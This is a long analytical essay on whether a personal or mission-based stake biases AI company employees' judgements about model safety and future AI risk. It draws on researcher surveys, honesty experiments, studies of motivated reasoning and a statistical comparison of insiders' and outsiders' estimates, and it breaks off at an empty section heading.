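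Safety testers ask a narrower question about capability, such as whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and the convenient answer for the company is "no". A "yes" may oblige it to add expensive safeguards and may lead the government to intervene. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Four days later, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) described the government's power to shut the company down as a difficulty for its planned share listing. A company therefore gains most from a model that is excellent at customers' work and falls just short of every danger threshold. Bias towards the company could lead its sales staff to overestimate a model's capability and its safety testers to underestimate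 it.

It is hardest to tell which answer serves the employee's interest when the question is how dangerous AI will become. A technology that might end civilisation must be very powerful, which appeals to investors. Talk of danger also helps to recruit people who want to work on safety. The researcher Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic for its safety reputation, according to the website The State of AI, before he resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". But talk of danger also frightens some customers and gives lawmakers a reason to restrict the whole industry.

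| Which answer helps with | Sales | Fundraising | Regulation | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this model safe to release? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How capable is it? | Very | Very | Not enough to trigger restrictions | Very |
| How dangerous will future AI be? | Not very, for most customers | Either, since danger suggests power but invites restrictions | Not very, unless new rules would hold rivals back more | Very, for people who want to work on safety |

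An employee's own interest can also differ from the company's. Safety researchers have more standing, and probably bigger budgets, if their colleagues believe that future AI could be catastrophic. Some of them might gain from a high estimate of the risk even if the sales department would prefer a low one.

### An explanation that can be reversed

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. When Coxon resigned, Hubinger publicly backed the warning and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took his post for either a terrible public relations mistake or calculated fear marketing before Anthropic's listing. Had Hubinger called the danger negligible, critics could have said that a shareholder was protecting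 sales. If self-interest explains both statements equally well, it is no reason to distrust either.

People use the same argument against safety researchers outside the companies, whose jobs supposedly depend on the risk being high. They could just as easily use it against scientists who study climate change or nuclear war.

This objection defeats a casual accusation of bias, but not one where the accuser specifies in advance what staff will say and when, because the two versions then predict different things.

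| | If staff exaggerate future danger | If staff play it down | If interest has little effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimates | Lower than public ones | Higher than public ones | The same as public ones |
| Estimates after leaving and selling all shares | Fall | Rise | Change only with new evidence |
| Timing of warnings | More before fundraising | Fewer before fundraising | Unrelated to fundraising |
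| Rules the company supports | Those that mainly burden rivals | As few as possible | Some that would cost the company itself |

Comparing employees' private and public estimates would catch only those who misstate their views. A sincerely biased employee would give about the same estimate in both, as the E-Settle agents did. What employees say after they leave is a better test, because they no longer have a stake in the answer.

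Some prominent employees speak more strongly about risk after they leave. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about risk, and put the odds of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent (Fortune, 2026). This suggests that working for a company can keep people quiet. It is weaker evidence that the job distorts what they believe, since Hinton was also revising an earlier view that general AI was decades away. People who resign in alarm also get more press coverage than those who leave for a better-paid job, who rarely publish their estimate of the risk.

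Hubinger's post came about ten weeks before the listing, which fits the advertising theory. The reactions of the company and the public fit it less well. Anthropic responded to Coxon's accusation by saying that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters, and Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Investors still bought a record $81.3 billion of shares, so the warnings evidently did not scare them off, but we can't tell whether they helped sell the shares.

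Companies' views on regulation give mixed evidence about whether they follow commercial interest. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI urged US senators in 2023 to require licences and outside audits for AI, but later told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership. One would expect this shift if a company's position followed its commercial interest, but the politics of AI had also changed, and people can oppose licensing without thinking AI is safe. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, a rule that would slow Anthropic too. However, Anthropic itself is trying only a 14-day wait, and a leading company loses less from a delay that applies to everyone than from one it adopts alone.

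Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the risks well but feel trapped in a race. Staff at both companies own valuable shares, so if Coxon is right, the money cannot explain why one group worries more. It would make more sense to look at who each company hires and what colleagues discuss.

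Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said that among AI developers' staff, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (The Washington Times, 2026). Senior people usually own more shares, so this counts against the idea that shares make staff play down future danger. But it is only one employee's impression, and the advertising theory would predict the same thing.

There is little support for assuming that AI company employees lean towards low estimates of future danger, as one would assume an auditor leans towards approving a client's accounts. When they judge whether a model is safe to release, their interest still clearly favours saying that it is.

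### Low risk now, high risk later

Hubinger also said that "the risk from present models is low", according to the radio station Gaydio. He was worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which might arise when AI systems build smarter versions of themselves. Many people at AI companies hold both views. The combination looks suspiciously convenient to a critic, because it lets the company sell today's model while claiming to work on the most important problem in the world.

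The two views are consistent because they concern different systems, and people outside the companies also hold both. The International AI Safety Report for 2026 concluded that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts, some from industry, how likely it is that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 0.08 percent if AI progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the figure rises to 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100.

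Hubinger's estimate is much more pessimistic than the panel's, since it concerns a worse outcome within a shorter time. Someone who wanted to play down future danger would be unlikely to choose that number. But an employee could sincerely hold both that estimate and a reassuring view of present models, whether or not self-interest had biased that view. Hearing the two together once therefore doesn't help us tell whether the employee is biased.

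Repeated low-risk ratings might affect a researcher's estimate of long-term risk, because each future model will be a current one when staff have to rate it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher expects a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over the next decade. Companies release 40 major models in that decade and rate the risk from each as "low", which the researcher takes to mean below 0.1 percent. Those risks add up to less than 4 percent. The remaining risk, more than 6 percentage points, must come from models that nobody rated, such as those used only internally, or from models that deserved a worse rating than they got.

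Someone who believes both statements should therefore expect to rate some model worse than "low" before long, and should be able to say in advance which test results would lead them to do so. If models keep getting closer to the abilities that worry staff, and staff keep concluding that the real danger lies with the next model, self-interest becomes a better explanation for their ratings.

### Warnings in a share prospectus

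Before selling shares to the public, a company has to publish a prospectus that describes its business and the main risks to investors. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that sufficiently advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies did not develop and deploy it responsibly. It also said its safeguards might be inadequate, NPR reports.

The State of AI argues that these warnings deserve more weight than earlier ones. For years, Anthropic could discuss extinction at little risk to itself, and doing so set it apart from its competitors, whereas a company is legally liable for what it puts in a prospectus. But that liability mostly encourages companies to warn. Under US securities law, investors who lose money can sue if the prospectus left out an important risk, but they have a much weaker case if it was disclosed. Lawyers therefore include almost any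 risk that might matter, and after Hubinger's post it would have been reckless to leave this one out. Because the warning protects the company from lawsuits, the company's willingness to publish it doesn't show that it is sincere.

The wording also doesn't indicate how likely the risk is. A company that put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten could publish the same sentence as one that put it at one in a million. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) treated the passage as a drafting problem for the law firms handling the listings and included an attempt at writing one. Specific facts, such as the training delay that Anthropic disclosed, are more informative because a company can get into legal trouble for describing something as a mere possibility when it has already happened.

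### What surveys of researchers show

The large surveys find no gap between industry and academic researchers in their views of future danger from AI, though we would expect one if working for an AI company strongly affected those views. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of people who had published at six leading AI venues. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. In both industry and academia, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 percent. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. About 3 percent named existential risk, and the share was much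 the same in industry and academia. Karanam gives no response rate, and people's greatest worry doesn't show how likely they think it is.

"Industry" in these surveys includes anyone who does AI research at a company. Staff at frontier AI companies are a small part of that group, so their views could differ a lot from the rest of the group's without changing the result much.

Studies that identify which respondents work at frontier AI companies are very small. *Existential risk from AI survey results* covers 44 people who worked on long-term AI questions in 2021. Respondents estimated how likely the future was to be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median estimate among OpenAI staff was 26 percent, the same as the median among all respondents who named an employer other than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit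 known for its pessimism. The median among MIRI staff was 70 percent. Only 27 people named an employer, so one or two more replies from OpenAI could have changed the comparison.

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, and most of these seven saw a clear path to AI systems that could automate AI research. Twenty of the 25 participants counted such automation among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth, and most of the participants with little concern about the risk were academics. If company staff played down future danger, we would see the opposite. But academics have their own interests. One PhD student said that raising such scenarios at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while company researchers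 said that their leaders encouraged the discussion.

AI company employees also seem to hold views similar to other experts' on AI progress and its economic effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that differences between AI company employees, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters were small compared with the disagreement within each group.

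Low response rates make all these comparisons uncertain. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the survey by Grace and colleagues because he thought many of its questions took the perspective of people who expect doom. If other sceptics did the same, the survey's estimates are too high. Staff and academics may also differ in how willing they are to reply. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that respondents to a 2019 survey, which had a 20 percent response rate, were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia.

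Bias would be hard to measure even if everyone answered a survey, because people choose employers partly based on what they already believe. Most theologians believe in God, for example, but few came to believe because a theology department hired them. Field and colleagues' interviewees at AI companies said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join such companies. People who think AI is dangerous may join a company to make it safer, or may refuse to work there. Differences in knowledge also complicate the comparison, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned.

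Equal estimates could therefore hide a large bias. Suppose people who join AI companies start with an average estimate of 15 percent, and working there gradually lowers it to 5 percent. If academics have always said 5 percent, a survey will show no difference between the groups. To detect the drop, researchers would have to ask the same people before they joined a company, while they worked there, and after they had left and sold their shares.

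## Belief in the company's mission

An auditor who warns investors that a client may fail can have done the job well even if the warning contributes to the failure. Auditors owe their duty to investors and lenders, and that duty does not depend on the client prospering. Many employees of frontier AI companies have a further reason to want their employer to succeed, because they believe the world will be safer if it stays ahead of its rivals. For them, a finding that slows the company down also sets back the cause they joined for, and this would still be true if they were paid in cash instead of equity.

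### The argument for staying in front

The belief amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Very powerful AI is coming, whether or not our company builds it.
2. The outcome will be better if a careful company like ours is at the front.
3. Staying at the front takes revenue, and revenue takes regular releases.
4. So we are justified in releasing this model.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends much of this in public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when many developers can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously". In an October 2026 post on X, he called the company's strategy a "race to the top", in which one developer raises the standard for the whole industry by showing how to build AI responsibly. According to the full text in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei thinks this is far more effective if that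 developer is at the frontier. The third premise also shaped ordinary work. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), Vendrov recalls joining in late 2022, when about forty people worked there, and finding the company pursuing dull uses such as automated customer support. The revenue would help it raise money, train bigger models and do more research.

There is decent evidence that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it. Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models, its most capable at the time, in February 2026. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that by October the company said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. A company that stopped alone would probably have delayed that ability by months. But the companies also influence when powerful AI arrives. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*,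 argues that Anthropic has sped up the race by pushing the frontier itself, giving Chinese developers stronger models to learn from, and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left about three months before publishing the letter. If Zarkesh is right, AI is coming this fast partly because each company assumes that the others will build it.

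The second premise is harder to check, because it makes claims about both the company's influence and its rivals. On influence, Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting precedents for transparency, publishing valuable safety research and working with politicians on regulation, but thinks its hostile view of competitors and of China has held back cooperation. On rivals, people outside the company disagree sharply with those inside. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Employees are badly placed to settle this, because they see their own company's safety work from the inside but learn about a rival's mostly from its failures.

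Revenue does matter for staying among the leading AI companies, but no single release is essential. Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from the general public for four months while it built stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks this probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", but the company remained one of the leaders.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Let *D* be the amount by which this company's lead would lower the chance of catastrophe, *k* the amount by which this release raises the chance of keeping the lead, and *r* the chance that the release itself causes a catastrophe. Leaving aside the model's other benefits, release makes the world safer only if

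*r* < *k* × *D*.

If a release adds 5 percentage points to the company's chance of staying ahead, an employee who thinks that lead would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 8 percent should accept a risk of up to 0.1 percent from the release. A colleague who thinks the rivals are reckless, and that the lead would cut the chance from 10 percent to 2 percent, should accept up to 0.4 percent. If both put the model's risk at 0.2 percent, the first will want to hold it back and the second will want to release it.

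Belief in the mission can bias a safety judgement by changing an employee's opinion of other companies, without changing anyone's estimate of how dangerous the model is. No test of the model would reveal this bias. Zarkesh describes from experience how Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of other companies, which gives it an incentive to keep distrusting them.

Zarkesh also thinks the company has gradually changed its position because of the argument. At first Anthropic was unsure whether to do research on making models more capable. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it saw pushing ahead as desirable. This looks like the gradual shift that Moore and colleagues described in auditors, though a company might also have good reasons to change its mind as its rivals and the technology change.

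### Rivals who believe the same thing

Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that leaders of several AI companies say they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares is from MIRI, the pessimistic non-profit whose staff appeared in the 2021 survey. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and OpenAI's founders had themselves worried about Google controlling the technology.

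If the staff at each of three companies think their own company is the most careful, at least two groups are wrong. They might instead defend the weaker belief that their company is more careful than whichever one would replace it. This could be true of nearly every company at once, if the replacement were always the least careful one. However, this belief justifies staying in business much better than it justifies being first.

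Amodei asks new recruits to tell the rival companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026). The idea is that a company will get sick of hearing the same complaint over and over. This is a sensible way to press rivals to improve, but it also means some employees begin the job by explaining why their new employer is better, and people tend to stick to positions they have already defended to someone else.

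Giving up the belief can be painful. Zarkesh found it "deeply unsettling" to consider that work done with pride might have made the world worse, and saw how strong this motivated reasoning had been only after leaving. Former employees also have a motive for bias, because they want to believe they were right to leave. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) reports that hundreds of conversations since leaving have made Zarkesh surer of the decision.

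### Cheating for the benefit of others

Some experiments suggest that people behave less honestly when someone else gains too. In *Self-serving altruism*, Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2013) gave 193 students five minutes to find pairs of numbers that added up to ten, and paid them 50 cents for each pair. Some students kept their own earnings, while others split their combined earnings equally in groups of two or three. The experimenters checked the answers in half the conditions. In the rest, students shredded their answer sheets and then reported their own scores.

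Scores were similar across group sizes when the experimenters checked them. When students could cheat, they reported 11.1 correct answers on average if they worked alone, 13.8 if they shared with one person and 15.9 if they shared with two.

Students in groups kept less of what they gained by cheating, which might have made cheating feel more acceptable. A second experiment, with 107 students, tested this by paying some $2 per answer, some $1, and some $1 with another $1 going to a stranger. Hidden marks let the researchers compare each student's claim with the real score. Of those who also earned money for a stranger, 56 percent cheated, compared with 28 percent of those paid $2 and 23 percent of those paid only $1. The cheaters who earned money for a stranger also felt less guilty, rating their guilt at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 5 for cheaters in the other two groups.

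These results need independent support. Harvard University revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct in other papers. Gino denies the misconduct. Gino's collaborators set up the Many Co-Authors project to check where the data in their joint papers came from. According to its *Paper #90* (2023), neither Ayal nor Ariely ever had the raw data for any of the three experiments in this paper, and nobody can provide data to reproduce the results. The second experiment had 107 participants, but one of its published tests has the degrees of freedom expected for 128, the number in the third experiment. This may only be a copying error.

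Ayal points out that other laboratories have found the same effect. Wiltermuth (2011), in *Cheating more when the spoils are split*, had already reported that people cheat more when they share the proceeds, and argued that they don't have to feel close to whoever benefits. Mokos, Fedor and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results in a preregistered experiment, *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*. They had 144 people, mostly students, roll a die in private 20 times. They could win money only by reporting the same number as a partner, who was secretly a computer program. For half of them, a win also sent a small donation to a charity they had chosen.

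Honest players would match about 3.3 times in 20. When the partner seemed to be cheating, the median player reported three matches without a charity and five with one, a difference that chance would rarely produce. When the partner seemed honest, the medians were three and four, a difference that chance could easily produce. Mokos and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people cheated less when the money went to an anonymous stranger than when they kept it. A respected cause may therefore be a better excuse for cheating than a stranger's gain, which is a concern for a company whose mission is to protect humanity.

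*Collaborative dishonesty* (Leib and colleagues, 2021) pools many experiments on people who lie together, with 10,923 participants in total. In Scientific American, the researchers report that groups took 35.6 percent of the extra profit they could have made by lying. They lied more in laboratories than in the field, and more when nobody outside the group suffered. This last effect should make AI staff more careful, since an unsafe release could harm a great many outsiders. It would restrain them less if they believed those outsiders were better off with their company in the lead.

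All these participants knew they were lying, but a biased safety researcher may be sincere, so the findings on guilt are more relevant here than the rates of cheating. Unease can prompt people to check their reasoning, and they may feel less of it when they think they are helping others.

### Acting for an employer one identifies with

A study of working adults comes closer to the situation at AI companies. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) examined unethical acts that employees commit to help their organisation, such as hiding a product's faults from customers. They predicted that people who strongly identify with their employer would do more of this, especially if they also believed in returning favours. In two field studies, employees who identified strongly with the organisation were more willing to act unethically for it if they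 also believed strongly in returning favours.

An Anthropic employee who believes in the mission, and whose shares have multiplied in value, owes the company a lot. But the field studies show only a correlation, and identifying with a company does not always push people towards wrongdoing. Sun, Shi and Wang (2022), in *Re-examine the influence of organizational identification on unethical pro-supervisor behavior*, argue that employees who identify with an organisation should be less willing to do wrong for a boss when it would hurt the organisation. *Feeling Identified vs. Behaving as Such* starts from the prediction that employees who identify with their company will behave more ethically, because they want to feel good about belonging to it.

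High ideals don't protect a company from misconduct either. Bingham, one of Umphress's co-authors, told BYU News in *Why employees do bad things companies they love* that Enron was a classic example of a "high-mission, strong-values organization". How loyal employees act depends largely on what they think loyalty requires. At a company that says its purpose is safety, loyalty might lead an employee to report that a model is dangerous.

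### How a mission could make staff more careful

People join these companies partly because they believe rivals would do worse, but many also joined because they were afraid of AI. Auditors rarely enter their profession because they fear accounting fraud, whereas an AI safety researcher may well have spent years worrying about the behaviour they now test for. Such people want to find the danger if it exists, and finding it would make their work feel worthwhile. They could even be biased towards seeing too much danger. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons may be an example. Amodei says that they are strict enough for biologists to joke about, and that rivals use them as a selling point against the company. Anthropic appears to have feared the worst misuse more than it minded losing some legitimate customers.

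A mission can also attract people who care less about money. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate admitted on an anonymous workplace site to having told the interviewer that they would be unhappy about such a fall. The candidate wanted to do good while building a business that would last. Amodei has reportedly worried that the sums involved could make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the mission.

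The question is easy to prepare for. Some candidates reportedly spend more than $4,000 on private coaching to get into the company, and any coach could work out the desired answer. Candidates lose nothing by giving that answer, so it does little to separate people who would accept the loss from people who just want the job. A candidate may also answer sincerely but feel differently two years later, when they hold $20 million in shares. Vendrov's recruiter went further and asked for a pledge to donate two-thirds of the equity, and Vendrov was not quite sure whether the job offer depended on saying yes.

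Still, the question may do some good after the interview. Recruits learn from it that management has at least imagined stopping. An employee who later recommends that Anthropic close could point out that the company asked about this in the interview, whereas an auditor who told a client to close would have no company value to appeal to.

Staff can be free to object and still talk themselves out of it. Vendrov found the leaders "very responsive to criticism" but doubted the company's high-level safety research. After losing every argument about whether the work mattered, Vendrov resolved to develop better arguments and be more open-minded. These are one junior employee's memories of a few months, and Vendrov warns that they lean towards emotional moments. They suggest how a thoughtful culture might discourage dissent without anyone forbidding it. In a company full of brilliant people who share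 a worldview, someone with a vague but correct worry may decide that it is mistaken.

Belief in the mission probably makes staff more willing to look for danger but less willing to stop when they find it. A researcher may test a model hard, report the results honestly, and still recommend release because a less careful company is close behind. In that case, belief in the mission would improve the risk report but lead to a worse decision about release.

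### Amodei's list and Calvin's list

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed to contradict its concern for safety. Amodei replied by listing nine decisions that had made AI safer at a commercial cost. The table follows Mowshowitz's grouping of the items.

| | Amodei's costly safety decisions | Calvin's contrary examples |
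|---|---|---|
| Models and customers | Delayed Mythos; filtered biological questions strictly; refused to sell to companies based in China | Let Claude lead 26 percent of AI development tasks; spent heavily on computing to speed up its own AI research |
| Company rules and reports | Published long risk reports and system cards | Dropped commitments to slow or stop on its own; added a weaker framework with no binding rules on internal use |
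| Law and government | Backed California's AI safety law, SB 53; supported export controls; clashed with the US Department of War | Sent Congress a draft bill that would override parts of state law |
| Public statements | Published an essay on AI policy | Told Congress that hacking incidents involving Claude came from a misconfiguration, then retreated; remarked that "you can't do safety from second place" |
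| Money and growth | Gave 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund | Agreed deals for $500 billion of computing; set up a team to design its own chips |

Amodei and Calvin hardly disagree about the facts, but they disagree about what the facts mean. Amodei called the chips, the computing and the use of Claude in development ordinary business, defended the changes to the company's rules as necessary flexibility, and accepted that the company could have handled the letter, the remark and the draft bill better. Someone who thinks the world is safer with Anthropic in front will see $500 billion of computing as a safety measure, while someone who doesn't will see it as the clearest evidence on Calvin's list that the company is racing.

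Neither list can show how often the company puts safety first, because each side chose its own examples. A company with 5,000 employees makes hundreds of significant decisions a year. If it made 300, Amodei would have 30 examples to choose from even if the company favoured safety in only a tenth of them, and Calvin would have 30 counterexamples even if it favoured safety in nine-tenths.

Lists of this kind can still disprove a sweeping claim. Amodei's makes it hard to argue that Anthropic never gives up money for safety, and Calvin's makes it hard to argue that safety always comes first. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's decisions were costly, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the company to make them. The Mythos delay is the most useful item for judging bias, because the company did hold back a valuable model. But it shows only that the company can delay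 a release, not whether an outside judge would have waited four months or eight.

Calvin's more promising suggestion, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), was that Anthropic's staff would have treated the same nine things as proof of greed if OpenAI had done them. That is a guess, but researchers could test it much as Moore and colleagues tested auditors. They could give staff at both companies identical descriptions of a safety decision, randomly attribute it to one company or the other, and ask whether it was responsible. To avoid the problem with the lists, they would need to draw the decisions from a complete record, such as every model release and every change to a safety policy in a given year. Any gap between the answers under the two labels would measure how far loyalty affects judgement, whichever company is actually more careful.

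### What growth does to the culture

Anthropic's employees never quite shared the same beliefs. Vendrov remembers a lunch when the company had about forty staff at which someone said they were all there because they feared AI could end humanity. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool, and there was an awkward pause. Around the same time, a co-founder objected to a free sushi dinner, saying it set the wrong tone and that rice and beans would be better.

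Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and three former employees and two people familiar with it told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median employee had been there about nine months in November. If that is right, about half the staff joined when the company was already worth hundreds of billions of dollars, when money was a more obvious reason to apply than in 2022.

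The same thing seems to have happened at OpenAI. One researcher there said that the company had roughly doubled in size every year, that newcomers brought the habits of Google or Amazon, and that most people have no strong beliefs about where their work is heading.

Anthropic's leaders do try to pass on their beliefs. Amodei writes essays and long internal memos for staff and gives twice-monthly talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests", according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). Zarkesh, who joined in October 2024, used to describe the culture as a "hive mind", which suggests that growth had not diluted it. Both accounts may be accurate, since a small research group can share a strong outlook that the sales department does not.

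Weaker belief in the mission would not necessarily make employees less biased. An employee who joined for the pay has no need to believe that Anthropic is better than OpenAI, and may judge the two more evenly. But that employee may also worry less about AI, and so be less inclined to keep testing after the first reassuring result. In any case, hiring has changed the average employee more than it has changed the co-founders who run the company.

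## Whether technical knowledge protects against bias

AI company staff know their models better than any outsider, and often better than an auditor knows a client. An auditor sees a company for part of each year and works mostly from records the client supplies. A researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI may have helped to train the model, used it every day before its release and read thousands of its transcripts. This knowledge should make the researcher's estimates more precise. It may not reduce bias, but precise estimates can be useful even when they are biased.

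### Bias and imprecision

When someone makes many estimates, the errors have two parts. The bias, *b*, is the average miss. The rest is scatter around that average, which statisticians measure by the variance, σ². If we square every error and take the average, we get

mean squared error = *b*² + σ².

The two parts add up because the scatter averages to zero. Technical knowledge mainly reduces the variance, σ², while a stake in the answer mainly affects the bias, *b*.

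In an invented example, a model would succeed in half its attempts to break into a type of company network. An insider who has worked with the model for months underestimates this success rate by an average of 6 percentage points, and the insider's estimates have a standard deviation of 4 points. An outsider with a week's access makes unbiased estimates, but their standard deviation is 12 points.

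| | Bias | Standard deviation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 6 points too low | 4 points | 36 + 16 = 52 |
| Outsider | None | 12 points | 0 + 144 = 144 |
| Insider with a larger bias | 11.3 points too low | 4 points | 128 + 16 = 144 |

The insider is biased but still a much better judge. The insider would become the worse judge only if the bias exceeded about 11.3 points, the square root of 144 − 16.

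But squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, and a company usually does more harm by underestimating a danger than by overestimating it. Suppose the company would choose weak safeguards if an estimate were more than 10 points too low. If the errors follow a bell curve, the insider makes this mistake 16 percent of the time and the outsider 20 percent. The insider now loses the advantage at a bias of only 6.7 points. So an insider with a smaller average error can still be a worse judge of whether a model is safe.

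An outsider who knew that the insider's guesses ran exactly 6 points low could add 6 points to each and cut the mean squared error to 16, far better than either could do alone. Knowing only the direction of the bias helps much less. If the outsider adds *c* points, the error becomes (*b* − *c*)² + σ², so the correction helps only if *c* is less than twice the true bias. If the true bias is 3 points and a suspicious outsider adds 12, the error rises from 25 to 97, and the outsider would have done better to use the insider's guesses unchanged. Readers of a risk report are in this position, since they can guess the direction of the company's bias on a release decision but have no measurement of its size.

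### Does skill reduce motivated reasoning?

Technical skill might help people notice when a convenient conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. It might also help them find reasons to reject an inconvenient one. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013) measured how well 1,111 American adults worked with numbers and tested these competing predictions in an experiment.

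Some participants read about a trial of a skin cream. In one version, 223 patients who used the cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. These figures count against the cream, because 75 percent of users improved, compared with 84 percent of non-users, but the large number of users who improved makes this easy to miss. Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as a study of crime in cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The correct reading favoured the ban in some versions but not in others.

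People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question. On the gun control question, people found the correct answer more often when it suited their politics. This advantage was about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 points among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people used their skill selectively. People can stop at the answer suggested by the largest number if they like it. If they dislike it, they look again, which only helps those who can work out the percentages.

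Later studies have cast doubt on the finding that the gap is wider among numerate people. A preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) did not clearly reproduce it. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. The original study also had relatively few people at the top of the numeracy scale, where the effect was supposed to be strongest. It is no longer safe to say that skill makes motivated reasoning worse, but none of these studies gives much support to the view that skill removes it.

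Professionals should be less biased in their work than people are about politics. Someone who misreads a table about gun control suffers no consequences and may even please their friends, whereas a professional has training in the particular task, colleagues who check the work, and a reputation to lose. The auditors whom Moore and colleagues tested had all of these advantages in their ordinary work and still favoured the company they imagined working for. Their bias was much smaller than either of the gaps on gun control, although the two experiments measured different things.

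AI safety staff probably fall between the two groups. They have the training, but they seldom learn whether their judgements about grave dangers were right, and many identify strongly with the company's mission.

Selective checking could also make a skilled researcher both more biased and more accurate. Suppose a team tests 50 dangerous models and 50 safe ones, and the test is wrong about one in five of each. The test raises 50 alarms, 10 of them false, and misses 10 dangerous models. Two researchers each re-examine only the alarms. Neither dismisses a true alarm, but the expert spots nine of the ten false ones and the novice spots three.

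| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms left standing (50 would be right) | 41 | 47 |
| False alarms | 1 | 7 |
| Dangerous models missed | 10 | 10 |
| Total wrong answers | 11 | 17 |

The expert makes fewer mistakes, but nearly all of them now consist of declaring a dangerous model safe. Every alarm the expert dismissed was false, so a reviewer checking those decisions one by one would find nothing to object to. The remedy is to re-examine reassuring results as rigorously as alarming ones. An expert who did both equally well would be left with only two wrong answers.

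### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

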